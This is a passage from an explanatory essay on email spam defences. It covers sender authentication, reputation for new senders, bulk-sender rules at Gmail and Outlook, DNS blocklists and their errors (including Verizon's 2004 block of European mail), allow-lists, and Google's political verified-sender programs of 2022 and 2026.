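These records are useless if a spammer can use another sender's identity. An IP address is hard to forge, but it doesn't identify a business well, because the business may change servers or share one with strangers. A domain identifies a business better, and receivers authenticate it with the SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks.

Suppose a bakery sends its newsletter through a mailing company. The message carries two sender addresses. The return address, where servers send error notices, belongs to the mailing company. The address in the From line, which the customer sees, belongs to the bakery. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*, a help page for senders whose mail has bounced, explains how the checks treat the two addresses.

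The receiver first applies SPF (Sender Policy Framework). It takes the domain in the return address and looks up the list of servers that the domain's owner has authorised. The connecting server is on the mailing company's list, so SPF passes. This shows that the mailing company sent the message, but not that the bakery had anything to do with it.

The receiver next checks DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The mailing company has added a digital signature using a secret key that the bakery set up for this purpose. The receiver verifies the signature with the matching public key, which it fetches from the bakery's domain. DKIM passes, which shows that somebody with the bakery's authority signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since.

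The last check, DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), requires the domain in the From line to match at least one of the domains that passed the first two checks. The SPF domain is the mailing company's and doesn't match, but the DKIM domain is the bakery's, so the newsletter passes. If neither had matched, the receiver would have looked up the bakery's published policy, where the bakery can ask receivers to reject such mail, quarantine it or take no special action.

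A fraudster can pass SPF and DKIM with his own domain while putting a bank's address in the From line. DMARC detects this mismatch. But if he registers a domain that looks like a courier company's and uses it in the From line, the message can pass all three checks. These checks establish which domain is responsible for a message, but not whether its owner is honest.

Authentication still makes a behavioural filter much more useful. With it, the bakery can change its mailing company without losing its reputation, and a spammer who forges its address won't ruin that reputation. The checks are less reliable for forwarded mail. If a university forwards a graduate's mail to Gmail, the university's server won't be on the original sender's SPF list. Google therefore doesn't require forwarded or mailing-list messages to have matching domains.

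### Why newcomers start with little trust

Authentication stops a spammer from using a reputable sender's name, but he can still register a new one. If new names are cheap, he can use one until its reputation is ruined and then switch to another. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this problem with a mathematical game.

In each round, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point, and if both cheat, neither gains anything. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gains 2 points, and the partner loses 1. After each round, some players leave and the same number of newcomers join.

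In a repeated game where players have permanent names, honest players can protect themselves by cheating anyone who cheated in the previous round. The threat makes cheating unprofitable, so everybody cooperates. This fails when players can change their names for free, because a cheat can come back as a newcomer and expect good treatment.

In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who are allowed to cheat them some of the time. A player who cheats and returns under a new name therefore loses more than the cheating gained. Innocent newcomers bear the same loss, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, the average gain falls from 1 point a round to about 0.95.

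The loss is small in this example, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement in the game does significantly better when the group is large and players sometimes make mistakes. In a large group somebody cheats in nearly every round, so players who distrusted newcomers only after a round with cheating would still distrust them nearly all the time.

An email provider accepts a limited amount of mail from a new domain and raises the limit as recipients show that they want the mail. Suppose the limit is 100 messages on the first day, and the provider recognises a spammer by that evening. If one recipient in 10,000 responds, the rate Cormack suggested, the spammer will use up 100 domains for each response. An honest firm that starts at 100 messages a day and doubles its volume every two days can reach 100,000 a day in about three weeks, and it has to do this only once.

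Friedman and Resnick considered slow starts less efficient than dues that benefit established players, since nobody gains from the newcomer's delay. But they modeled reputation mainly as an incentive to behave well. A mail provider also needs to find out what kind of sender it is dealing with, and a small first mailing provides some evidence while limiting the harm.

Slow starts are much less effective against a spammer who controls many machines. The addresses in Ramachandran and Feamster's study sent an average of about eight messages each to the trap domain, and a limit on each address would hardly have affected most of them. A spammer who hijacks an established account can avoid the slow start altogether.

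People who write a few personal messages a day won't notice a limit on volume. It mainly burdens honest organisations that need to reach many people at once, such as a charity set up after a flood or a company that has just changed its name. Small organisations may never send enough mail to build a strong record. Google also withholds some reputation data on days when a sender's volume is low, to protect its users' privacy, so these senders may not see how Gmail rates them.

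Friedman and Resnick examined two alternatives. One is an entry fee for each new name, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may exclude honest newcomers who are poor. The other is to have a trusted organisation issue each person a single certified name for each community, using encryption so that even the organisation can't tell which name belongs to whom. People who used their certified name would show that they couldn't return with a clean record. Using this system for email would require somebody to check the identity of every sender in the world.

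### The rules for bulk senders

The largest mail providers have turned some of these expectations into rules. Google's *Email sender guidelines* have applied since February 2024 to everyone who writes to personal Gmail accounts, with extra requirements for domains that send 5,000 or more messages a day. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* introduced similar requirements in May 2025 for large senders to Outlook.com, its consumer mail service.

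| Requirement | Gmail, all senders | Gmail, bulk senders | Outlook.com, bulk senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF and DKIM | Either one | Both | Both |
| DMARC, with a matching From domain | Not required | Required | Required |
| Unsubscribing | No special rule | One click, for marketing mail | Easy to find and use |
| Complaint rate | Below 0.3% | Below 0.3% | No published limit |

Yahoo announced similar requirements for authentication and unsubscribing in 2024, according to *Gmail Enforcement 2025*, a guide from PowerDMARC, which sells authentication services.

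A complaint rate of 0.3 percent means 15 complaints for every 5,000 messages that reach the inbox. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* advises senders to stay below 0.1 percent, or five complaints, because delivery starts to suffer above that level. When a sender crosses 0.3 percent, its mail becomes more likely to go to spam, though it isn't automatically rejected. The sender also can't get Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3 percent for seven days in a row.

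Google treats technical faults more strictly. If a bulk sender's mail fails authentication or arrives over an unencrypted connection, Gmail may delay it, reject it or put it in the spam folder. In November 2025 Google announced stricter enforcement, including temporary and permanent rejections. The requirements stayed the same (Spam Resource, *Google warns*, 2025).

Microsoft has described its enforcement inconsistently. BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reported that the company began on 5 May 2025 to reject mail that failed the new checks, and Microsoft's help page for bounced mail also describes rejection. But according to its policy page, such mail goes to the junk folder first, and Microsoft may reject it if the sender doesn't fix the problem.

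These rules single out a class of senders, but unlike most class rules, they let members comply and keep sending. A bulk sender can publish the right records, add an unsubscribe link and email as many people as before, whereas a sender in a blocked country can do little about the block. Google's error codes also identify the technical fault, so an honest sender can find out what to correct. The size of a mailing is also part of a sender's conduct, and a careless or dishonest mailing does more damage when it goes to a million people than when it goes to ten.

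Spammers can comply with the technical rules too. They can publish authentication records, and they can stay below 5,000 messages a day by dividing a mailing among several domains. Google adds together all the mail from a domain and its subdomains, but it counts separately registered domains separately. Each domain still has to pass SPF or DKIM and keep its complaint rate below 0.3 percent. The rules therefore make spam easier to trace to a domain, but the filters still have to judge whether people want it.

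The rules can also be hard on honest senders. A domain that reaches the bulk threshold once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Google enforces its rules faster for new domains, which it defines as those that have not sent more than 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts since the start of 2024. An old organisation that has always sent little mail therefore counts as new. Google also judges a primary domain's compliance using mail from all its subdomains, so complaints about one university department's newsletters count against every other department.

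## What happens when a whole network is blocked?

Mail operators who refuse whole groups of addresses usually do so with shared blocklists, which one organisation compiles and thousands of others consult.

### How a server consults a blocklist

In 1997 two software engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, began keeping a list of IP addresses that had sent them spam. Other operators wanted to use the list, so Rand and Vixie distributed it through the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory computers use to turn a domain name into an IP address. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) describes the method, which most blocklists still follow.

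Suppose a machine at 192.0.2.99 connects to a mail server that uses a blocklist called bad.example.com. The server reverses the four numbers, adds the name of the list and looks up 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com in the DNS, as it would look up a website. If the address is on the list, the DNS returns a dummy address, usually 127.0.0.2. If it isn't, the DNS returns an error indicating that no such name exists. The list's operator can also attach a short explanation, which the mail server often copies into its error message to the sender. The server can do this before the sender transmits the message, so it doesn't have to store or read the spam.

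Levine warned that anyone who uses a blocklist trusts the people who run it to manage part of their server. Some operators closed their lists by adding every address on the internet, which caused any server still using them to reject all its mail. In *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, Lewis and Sergeant (2012) told operators never to do this and to give at least a month's warning before closing a list.

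### Getting on the list and off it

*HADES Attack*, a 2025 study by Li, Lu and colleagues, examined 29 organisations that run blocklists. They rely mainly on spam traps, but some also use data from partners or from the mail they filter for customers.

Over 15 months, customers of Coremail, a large Chinese mail provider, tried to send 187,990 messages to spam traps belonging to Spamhaus, the most widely used blocklist operator. Many of the trap domains were misspellings of popular ones, so some of these customers had probably just mistyped an address.

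Most of the 29 organisations remove entries automatically after a time and let senders ask for earlier removal. Three charge for early removal, in some cases as much as $500. Lewis and Sergeant had said that operators must not charge such fees, which they considered close to extortion. Another organisation accepts requests only from the blocked address. A business that uses a mail company's shared server can't do this because it doesn't control the server.

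### Addresses that should not send mail directly

Some blocklists contain individual addresses that were listed because of bad conduct. Spamhaus's Exploits Blocklist, for example, covers addresses where Spamhaus (2024) has observed infected machines. However, several households may share one address, and only one of them may have the infected machine.

Spamhaus' *Policy Blocklist (PBL)* lists addresses without accusing their users of anything. It covers more than 1.4 billion addresses, almost 40 percent of the usable addresses in IPv4, the older and still common numbering system. Most of the addresses belong to ordinary internet connections, which have no reason to deliver mail directly to a recipient's server.

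When someone sends an email from home, their computer normally logs in to their provider's mail server with a password, and that server delivers the message. The recipient's server checks the IP address of the provider's server, which isn't on the PBL, and accepts the connection. If an infected computer in the same home tries to deliver spam directly, the recipient's server finds the home's IP address on the PBL and refuses the connection. The criminal who controls the computer then has to send the spam through the provider's mail server, where the provider has a chance to notice it.

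The PBL therefore restricts a whole class of senders but does little harm to the huge number of innocent people in it, because they already send their mail by another route. Internet providers enter many of the address ranges themselves. According to Spamhaus, a person who runs a mail server on a fixed address can usually get it excluded within about 15 minutes. The exclusion lasts a year, but Spamhaus cancels it immediately if it detects spam.

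This kind of list does more damage when its ranges are wrong. Rossow, Czerwinski and colleagues compared four blocklists with an anti-spam company's allow-list for 20 days in August 2009 in *Detecting Gray in Black and White*. On average, 6.3 percent of the 11,936 addresses on the allow-list were also on a blocklist, usually the PBL. These addresses made about one in 6,300 of the connections the researchers could observe. Some sent almost nothing but spam, so the overlap includes mistakes in the allow-list as well as the blocklists.

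SORBS, a blocklist operator that closed in 2024, kept a similar list of home connections much less carefully. In December 2010, Word to the Wise's *GFI/SORBS considered harmful, part 2* reported that SORBS had wrongly included a range of 131,072 Yahoo addresses. One belonged to a server that sent mail for Yahoo's discussion groups. SORBS's owner had known about the error since the previous day but was still publishing it. Internet providers also complained that SORBS would correct an error and then reload the bad data a few weeks later.

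### Blocking a provider to make it act

Some blocklist operators deliberately list honest senders. A message to NANOG (2003), a forum for North American network operators, described how such a block could grow. The operator would first list the spammer's address, then the smallest registered range around it, then the whole provider. If the spam continued, the operator might list the mail servers of the company that connected the provider to the internet.

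In another message to NANOG (2003), a Spamhaus representative said that a blocklist called SPEWS did this and that Spamhaus did not block whole providers in this way. But Spamhaus's later policy, which Egressif quotes in a guide to sender reputation, allows it to list an entire network that has ignored its notices for a long time.

These blocks are much more harmful than the PBL because honest customers have no ready alternative. A shop that rents a server from a blocked provider can't expel a spammer who uses the same provider. It can't ask for removal from Spamhaus's main list either, since Spamhaus's *Frequently asked questions* says the request must come from the provider. The shop can complain, move to another provider or pay another company to deliver its mail, and each option puts pressure on the provider.

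The argument for this pressure is that a provider earns money from spammers while other networks bear most of the cost. Spamhaus says any network that wants to exchange mail with users of its lists must enforce anti-abuse rules on all its customers. Dark Reading's *Spamhaus Shows What's Next For Block Listing* describes receivers as exhausted by dealing with one incident after another from providers that won't act.

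The threat of blocking seems to influence providers. *Modelling Incentives for Email Blocking Strategies*, a 2005 paper by Serjantov and Clayton, reported that some providers scanned their customers' machines for security faults and told them what to fix. Demon Internet, a large British provider, told the researchers that other networks gave it time to deal with spam because it had done so reliably in the past.

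They also heard about a large American provider that never closed spammers' accounts. Other networks blocked many of its mail servers, so its customers couldn't send mail. The company changed its policy only when the block reached its corporate server and its executives couldn't send mail either. If this account is right, blocking worked, but cutting off ordinary customers achieved nothing.

Outsiders have trouble telling whether a block is fair. In 2003 a provider complained to NANOG that Spamhaus had blocked its entire network, and Spamhaus replied that the provider was a spam operation. Levine told NANOG (2025) that everyone on a blocklist insists it is a mistake, that many lie, and that the occasional real error is hard to spot among the false complaints. Two months later, NANOG's own mailing list servers appeared on one of Spamhaus's automated lists. Levine expressed surprise in *NANOG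 Mailing List IPV4 hosts are in Spamhaus RBL* (2025), because he considered the error rate low and hadn't seen such a false positive for some time.

### A rule for deciding when to block

Serjantov and Clayton proposed a simple test for a provider, A, that is deciding whether to accept mail from another provider, B. A should accept it if:

U(C_B) − |C_A| × V_B(C_B) ≥ 0

C_B stands for B's customers, and U(C_B) is the value to A of being able to email them. V_B(C_B) is the harm from the spam that B's customers send to one random email address, whether deliberately or because their computers are infected. Multiplying this by |C_A|, the number of A's customers, gives the total harm to A.

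Suppose provider A has 10,000 customers, and spam from provider B costs each of them a tenth of a penny a day, or £10 in total. If contact with B's customers is worth £15 a day to A's customers, A should accept B's mail. If B had just as many infected computers but far fewer honest customers, contact might be worth only £5, and A should block it. If B belongs entirely to spammers, nobody at A wants to write to it, so A should clearly block it. A provider therefore has to consider the value of contact as well as the amount of spam.

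Serjantov and Clayton's formula leaves out the value A's customers get from receiving mail from B, because people rarely learn about mail that never reached them. Those who do find out tend to blame the sender, so a provider that blocks too much loses little.

This omission matters because A can refuse B's mail and still send mail to B. Under the formula, A has a reason for restraint only if blocking B also prevents A from writing to B's customers, for instance because B blocks A in return. Serjantov and Clayton thought that retaliation might work for a large provider, but that a much larger A might not care if a small B blocked it. Small networks therefore have the least protection against unfair blocking.

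### What blocking would have done at Demon

Serjantov and Clayton also examined about 55.6 million messages that Demon received from 13,378 networks over 14 days in April and May 2005. Demon's filter classified 66.5 percent of the messages as spam, which leaves about 18.6 million wanted messages, or 1.33 million a day.

If Demon had blocked the 100 networks that sent it the most spam, it would have stopped about three-quarters of the spam. It would also have lost about half a million wanted messages a day, or 38 percent of its wanted mail. The networks that sent the most spam also tended to send a lot of wanted mail, partly because they had so many customers.

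The researchers then looked for networks that sent almost nothing but spam. Of the 6,547 networks that had each sent Demon no more than 28 wanted messages during the fortnight, only 14 had each sent more than 560 spam messages. Blocking those 14 would have stopped 21,945 spam messages and 165 wanted ones.

| Networks blocked | Share of all spam stopped | Share of wanted mail lost | Spam stopped for each wanted message lost |
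|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 that sent the most spam | About 75% | About 38% | About 4 |
| 14 that sent almost only spam | 0.06% | Less than 0.001% | 133 |

The careful version would have done very little harm, but it would have stopped only about one spam message in 1,700. Even that result depended on hindsight, because the researchers chose the 14 networks after seeing the whole fortnight's mail. In a one-day sample from a few weeks earlier, another network had sent 9,948 messages, all of them spam. During the fortnight, the same network sent just 40 spam messages and 34 wanted ones, so a block left over from the earlier day would have stopped nearly as many wanted messages as spam. Demon told the researchers that blocks often lasted this long, because some networks were quick to block and slow to unblock.

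Demon estimated that its filter cost an average of 0.04 pence per rejected message. At that rate, blocking the 14 networks would have saved less than £9 in the fortnight, and blocking the 100 would have saved about £11,000. The true savings would have been smaller, since filtering one more message costs almost nothing once the equipment is in place. But if a provider's servers are overloaded, a broad block can postpone the expense of buying more equipment.

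### Verizon blocks Europe

Michael Boni, a lawyer for customers of the American internet provider Verizon, believed the company had blocked mail from abroad because its servers couldn't handle the increase in mail before the 2004 holidays, according to RCPmag's *Verizon Offers Refunds to Customers for Spam Filter Snafus* (2006). A Verizon spokeswoman denied that the company had designed its filters to target particular regions.

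Gartner's *Verizon's E-Mail Embargo Enrages* (2005) reported that on 22 December 2004 Verizon began refusing mail from address ranges belonging to British and other European providers. Verizon had about three million broadband customers at the time. EDRi's *Verizon blocks European e-mail* (2005) said the block also covered China and New Zealand.

In *Verizon blocks European email by default*, Trei (2005) passed on a news report that Verizon's servers refused European connections by default. European senders in effect had to be on an allow-list. MessageLabs, an email security company, complained and waited two days for Verizon to accept connections from its servers. EDRi reported that people who ran their own mail servers had no chance of getting through. In mid-January, Waters (2005), a mail administrator, wrote in *Verizon.net email fixed* that his main server could reach Verizon again,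 with "only a month of email gone".

Gartner's publication, Wired News, checked several of the blocked senders against a list of known spammers kept by MAPS, which had taken over Rand and Vixie's blocklist. None was on it. Ashley Friedlein, who ran a consulting firm in London, had got error messages when he wrote to Verizon customers but assumed their inboxes were full. Some of his blocked messages were replies. Verizon hadn't warned its customers, and its spokesman suggested that those waiting for something important "might want to make a phone call".

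Customers sued Verizon, including a lawyer with British clients and people with relatives overseas. Under a settlement proposed in 2006, customers could receive $3.50 for each month affected, up to $28 for lost mail from Asia and $21 for lost mail from Europe, according to Chief Marketer's *Verizon Settles Over Spam Blocking*. The customers' lawyers would receive $1.4 million. Verizon agreed to change its methods but kept the right to use blocklists "as long as a serious threat remains".

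In *Verizon pays for spam blockade*, the blogger brian (2006) defended Verizon. He was surprised that a provider that large had used such a crude method, but he argued that nobody guarantees email delivery and that people should blame the spammers. His defence would be stronger if Verizon had told its customers about the block so they could arrange another way to receive their mail.

Verizon's block is an exception to Serjantov and Clayton's view that providers get away with blocking too much, because it covered most of a continent for months and dozens of customers compared their experiences online. If Verizon had blocked only a few small foreign networks, far fewer customers would have had missing messages to compare.

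### How much depends on a few lists

In 2005 a provider like Demon had to stay on good terms with many receivers. Over four weeks, more than 100 of its customers wrote to each of 2,601 destinations, any of which could have blocked Demon's mail. When receivers share a blocklist, they rely on the same decisions about whom to block. A mistaken entry on a popular list therefore affects many receivers at once, but the provider can restore its access to them by getting that one entry removed.

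Li and colleagues measured this concentration using 190 million error messages that Coremail received between June 2022 and September 2023. Receivers for 307,244 domains named a blocklist when they refused mail. About nine in ten of these domains used Spamhaus, and 95 percent relied on only one blocklist. Of the 100 domains that received the most mail from Coremail's customers, 53 used a blocklist. The true counts are probably higher, because some receivers don't name the list they used.

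In a separate test of 15 popular mail services, seven refused more than 99 percent of the messages sent from an address on Spamhaus's list. Broader lists have much less influence. The study found UCEPROTECT, which publishes lists of whole networks as well as single addresses, in use at about 1 percent of the domains. It doesn't show how many of those domains used the network lists.

Relying on blocklists in this way also gives attackers a reason to tamper with them. Li and colleagues found that outsiders could get innocent mail servers onto the lists of 14 of the 29 organisations. They tested this on their own servers, which were listed within a day and stayed listed for 7 to 30 days. If an attacker did the same to a mail company's shared server, every customer using it could lose the ability to reach much of the internet. They reported the problem to all 14 organisations. Five acknowledged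 it, but only one said it was willing to fix it, and the others held back because of the cost.

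## What does an allow-list gain and lose?

An allow-list names the senders a receiver wants, so it doesn't have to be updated for every new spammer as a blocklist does. Allow-lists differ mainly in who chooses the names and what happens to a stranger's first message.

### Four kinds of list

The simplest allow-list is a person's own contacts. Google (2022) told American election regulators that mail from an address in a Gmail user's contacts goes to the inbox, with rare exceptions such as messages containing malware. A stranger's first message goes through the ordinary spam filter. Used this way, a contact list protects friends from the filter's mistakes without harming strangers. Amazon's Kindle e-readers use a stricter version. Only Amazon and addresses the owner has approved can send documents to the device, so a stranger's first message never arrives. Few owners mind, since strangers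 rarely have a good reason to send them documents.

A company can list the domains of its suppliers, clients and banks. Mail from those domains skips some or all of the checks. The company refuses a stranger's first message or holds it until an employee releases it. One entry covers a supplier's whole staff, but an entry for gmail.com would admit anybody with a free account, so the company has to list the individual addresses of correspondents who use such services.

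In an accreditation scheme, an outside organisation checks bulk senders and publishes a list of those it approves, which mail providers consult. Some accreditors are non-profit and require senders to pass technical tests, while others charge a fee. An accredited sender's first message to a provider can skip some filters. Messages from strangers without accreditation go through the usual filters. People who send a few personal emails have little reason to apply, so accreditation mainly helps organisations.

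A challenge-response system holds the first message from a sender who isn't on the allow-list and automatically sends back a query, which may ask the sender to click a link or copy distorted letters. If the sender answers, the system delivers the message and adds the address to the allow-list. A spammer who used a false return address never sees the query.

As Mislove and colleagues noted, such tests also stop some honest senders. If two people who both use challenge-response try to correspond, each system may hold the other's query. When a spammer forges somebody's return address, the queries that help keep the recipient's inbox clean go to that bystander as unwanted mail, along with misdirected error notices.

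### The case for listing wanted senders

Foster (2026), in *Known Senders as Antispam*, argued for allow-lists in a forum for mail administrators. He called blocking bad senders and bad content "a losing process because the problem is infinite", whereas the mail an organisation wants is finite. His organisation had built a list of known senders with a program that read the log of accepted mail each night. Known senders accounted for 98 percent of incoming volume, and Foster concluded that essentially all the risk came from the other 2 percent.

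If those proportions hold, an allow-list has two large advantages. Suppose an office receives 10,000 messages, of which 9,800 come from known senders and are wanted. A content filter that wrongly flags 1 percent of wanted mail would hide 98 of them. If known senders skip the filter, the office loses none of those messages and has only 200 left to examine, so it can use a slower, more careful program or even a person to check them. The office also no longer depends on recognising each new trick, because a spammer who rewrites the message or registers a new domain is still an unknown sender.

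Foster quarantined strangers' messages instead of refusing them. He began with strangers who sent mail directly from their own domains, because they sent most of the spam at the time, including offers of free gifts and confirmations of payments nobody had made. Strangers who wrote from Gmail or Yahoo were a smaller problem, and the existing filters caught most of their spam. But those filters also mistakenly quarantined important messages from clients because they contained photos taken with mobile phones.

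On one early day, the new rule stopped 8 frauds and 17 unwanted advertisements but also delayed 6 acceptable messages. Another forum user asked what would happen to a message from a possible new client. Foster replied that it would wait in quarantine, usually until he checked it the next morning, and that the sender would get no notice of the delay.

After two months, Foster reported that 97.3 percent of the messages quarantined under this rule were unwanted and 2.7 percent were wanted. In his summary, he said that 98 percent of all messages came from known senders and that 98 percent of messages from unknown senders were malicious. His detailed figures are less favourable. More than half of the messages he counted were addressed to people who didn't exist. The table recalculates the shares without those messages.

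| What decided the message's fate | Share of messages with a valid recipient |
|---|---|
| Sender on the allow-list | 57% |
| Content filter | 22% |
| Sender on the blocklist | 14% |
| Quarantine for unknown senders | 4% |
| Other quarantine rules | 2% |

The allow-list therefore settled most cases, but Foster still needed a content filter for more than a fifth. Calling everything in the quarantine "malicious" is also too strong, since advertisements outnumbered frauds by two to one on the early day.

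The 2.7 percent figure is the share of quarantined mail that was wanted, not how often the rule delayed wanted strangers. A rule that quarantines every stranger of a certain kind delays all the wanted strangers of that kind, however much spam it catches. At Foster's site, it delayed only about 10 wanted messages in every 10,000 with a valid recipient. But this is one administrator's account of one site, and he judged the quarantined messages himself. A newspaper that relies on tips from the public, or a shop that gets most of its orders from new customers, would have many more wanted strangers and would need someone to check the quarantine all day.

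### How lists go wrong

A receiver can't name in advance everyone they will want to hear from, such as next year's clients or an old friend who has just found their address. An allow-list treats these senders the same as a spammer with a new domain. To tell them apart, someone has to read the quarantine, check applications or run the kind of filter that the list was supposed to replace.

Lists also go out of date. If a supplier changes its name and domain, its next invoice comes from a sender that isn't on the list. The old entry can do more damage than the missing one, because if the supplier lets its former domain expire, anybody can register it and send mail as a listed sender. Authentication doesn't help, because the new owner controls the domain. Rossow and colleagues found that some addresses on an anti-spam company's allow-list were sending almost nothing but spam. If a program compiles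 the list from accepted mail, it may add the sender of any spam message that gets through, unless a person checks the additions.

A criminal can also use the name of a sender already on the list. SPF, DKIM and DMARC make that name difficult to forge, but they don't stop someone who has stolen a supplier's password. The thief can write from the supplier's real account and ask the company to pay its next bill into a different bank account. The more checks a listed sender skips, the more useful the stolen account becomes. Gmail limits this danger by still checking mail from a user's contacts for malware.

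Finally, whoever keeps a list has power over who gets heard. This hardly matters when people keep lists of their own contacts. But an accreditor funded by senders' fees has a reason to overlook complaints about those senders. A large mail provider can also make it easier for a group of senders to reach millions of people, without those people asking for it. Google has done this twice for American political campaigns.

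### The Gmail pilot of 2022

In July 2022, after Republicans complained that Gmail was unfairly filtering their fundraising appeals, Google proposed a pilot program to let political committees' email bypass its spam filters. It first asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates campaign finance, whether this would be legal, because American corporations may not contribute to federal candidates and a free service can count as a contribution. Many Gmail users objected in comments to the commission, according to The Well News' *Gmail Users Widely Pan Proposal to Let Political Ads Bypass Spam Filters*. The commission allowed the pilot in *Advisory Opinion 2022-14* (2022), reasoning that Google gives everyone spam filtering for free and had commercial reasons for changing it, such as protecting its brand and learning how to improve Gmail.

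Google chose political committees partly because a public register made them easy to identify. A committee had to apply from the email address on its FEC registration form. Google told the commission that other industries with many bulk senders had no such clear way to prove their identity. It also cited a man imprisoned for fraud schemes in which he emailed more than 42,000 people fake appeals from Donald Trump's campaign. An impostor like him could not have joined the pilot, but he could still have emailed Gmail users from outside it.

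Google said that members' mail would skip its regular spam detection but not its checks for phishing, malware and illegal content. Google would put a prominent banner on the first message from a member to ask whether the recipient wanted more. If the recipient said no, later messages from that sender would go to the spam folder. Members also had to include a one-click unsubscribe link and act on requests within 24 hours. In return, they could see what share of their mail reached inboxes.

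Word to the Wise's *Gmail Program for Election Mail* (2022) explained the change by dividing Gmail's filtering into two levels. A general filter makes a default decision from the sender's overall reputation, and a personal filter can override it based on how one user has treated similar mail. On this account, members were exempt from the general filter but not the personal one. The pilot resembled challenge-response, except that the recipient answered the query instead of the sender. Every member could show at least one message to each person on its mailing list.

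That could mean more than one message per committee. Each committee could enrol up to five domains that it had registered at least 30 days earlier, and a spam report moved only later mail from the same domain to the spam folder. A recipient might therefore have had to report the same committee five times.

Google suspended a member for a week if more than 5 percent of its mail on a single day drew spam reports, according to the policy quoted in *Gmail Political Pilot Program* (Nespola Lantz, 2022). Word to the Wise, which advises bulk senders, called the limit very generous because even its worst clients at the time had complaint rates below 2 percent. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because members could reach people whose filters would otherwise have hidden their mail, and the banner gave those people an easy way to report it.

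The pilot ran from 13 September 2022 to 31 January 2023, according to Google's *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation*. Mailgun's *Verified, not invited* reported that more than 100 committees took part. That shows campaigns were interested in the pilot, but not whether Gmail users wanted their mail.

### The program returns in 2026

Google announced a new version in August 2026 and opened it on 8 September, eight weeks before the midterm elections. It is open to candidates, parties, political action committees (PACs, which raise money for candidates or causes) and similar organisations. It differs from the pilot in these main ways.

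| | 2022 pilot | 2026 program |
|---|---|---|
| Level of politics | Federal | Federal, state, local and tribal |
| Who checks identity | Google, using FEC records | Campaign Verify, a non-profit organisation |
| Complaint limit | 5% of a day's mail | Below 0.3%, averaged over 14 days |
| Penalty | One-week suspension | Seven-day suspension or permanent removal |
| Ordinary spam filtering | Members skip it | Google doesn't say |

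To join, a committee must prove its identity and its control of a domain to Campaign Verify. *Gmail Verified Sender Program* (Cocito, 2026) puts the cost of the identity check at about $100 for a two-year election cycle. The domain must host the committee's public website or redirect to it, and Campaign Verify rejects free and shared domains, according to CaptainDNS's *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails* (2026). The committee must also authenticate its mail with SPF and DKIM and register the domain with Google's Postmaster Tools.

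Sources differ on whether members need their own IP address. CaptainDNS quoted an instruction from Google that no other sender should share the domain's IP address. According to Spam Resource's *Google Resurrects Its Verified Political Sender Program* (2026), a later clarification seems to mean that members can share one. This matters to small campaigns, which often send through a mailing company's shared servers.

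### Do members bypass the filter?

*Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026), a New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, said that members of the program could "more easily bypass" Gmail's spam filter. Horne (2026), in *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political, fundraising emails*, wrote that members would avoid the usual filtering. Cocito, writing for the campaign software company NGP VAN, denied this, saying that the program "isn't an allowlist" and that Gmail still considers a member's reputation and complaints before deciding where to put a message.

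Member committees probably get a lighter form of spam filtering from Google, but only Google knows how much lighter. In the policy Mailgun quotes, Google promises to help committees "reliably deliver policy-compliant and non-abusive messages" and warns that mail from a suspended member goes back to standard spam filtering. That would be no penalty if members were already subject to the standard filter, so their mail must be treated differently. In 2022, Google said that members' mail skipped spam detection. It no longer says this, and it says that delivery still depends on how recipients respond.

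### Entry by class, membership by conduct

The program admits senders by class. A food bank can't join, even if its readers have enjoyed its newsletter for twenty years, because charities don't qualify. Advocacy groups organised as social welfare organisations under American tax law don't qualify either, however political their work. A candidate's committee that registered last month does qualify, although it has no record to judge. This rule is milder than blocking a whole network, because the food bank can still write to Gmail users through the ordinary filter.

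Once a committee joins, its conduct determines whether it stays. The 0.3 percent limit is no stricter than Google's limit for all senders to Gmail, but exceeding it has a more definite result. Google suspends the member for seven days or, for a serious breach, removes it permanently. A suspended member is readmitted automatically within seven days once it has fixed the problem.

The complaint rate may be a better measure for allow-list members than for other senders. An ordinary sender's rate can fall because Gmail sends more of its mail to spam. If members' mail reaches more inboxes, their rate will better reflect what recipients think of it.

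Averaging the complaint rate over 14 days leaves room for abuse, however. Suppose a committee sends 100,000 messages to inboxes every day. 100 people complain on each of the first thirteen days, and a misleading appeal draws 2,000 complaints on the fourteenth. The rate on the last day is 2 percent, but the average is 0.24 percent, so the committee stays on the allow-list.

Complaints are also a poor way to detect successful fraud. Some Democrats told the Times they feared the program would help "scam PACs", which spend little of the money they raise on campaigns. Such a PAC can pass the identity check because it is registered. Donors who believe its appeals have no reason to report them as spam, so it might pass the conduct test too.

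The program also lets Google decide which class of sender gets special treatment. In 2022 the company considered offering the same features to government agencies, non-profit organisations and senders of class-action notices, but in 2026 it again admitted only political committees. Josh Nelson, who runs a progressive advertising company, said in Campaigns & Elections' *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail’s Spam Filters* that campaigns should follow the same rules as other bulk senders. Google replied to such criticism that the program keeps users "fully in control of their inboxes". Users can unsubscribe, block a sender or report spam, but only after the mail arrives and separately for each sender.

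Spam Resource wanted to watch the program for a while, perhaps a whole campaign cycle, before judging it. The midterm elections were on 3 November 2026, but no figures on members' complaints, suspensions or inbox delivery appear to have come out since.

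## Which approach makes the cheaper mistakes?

An allow-list lets little spam through but blocks wanted messages from strangers, while a filter considers strangers' messages but lets more spam through. Counting errors can't settle which approach is better. Virus Bulletin's *Measuring and marketing spam filter accuracy* (2005) compared two filters on 7,000 spam messages and 3,000 wanted ones. One missed 70 spam messages and lost 3 wanted ones. The other caught all the spam but lost 73 wanted messages. Both were 99.27 percent accurate, but few people would consider them equally good. To choose, a receiver has to decide how much harm each kind of mistake does.

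### When to refuse a message

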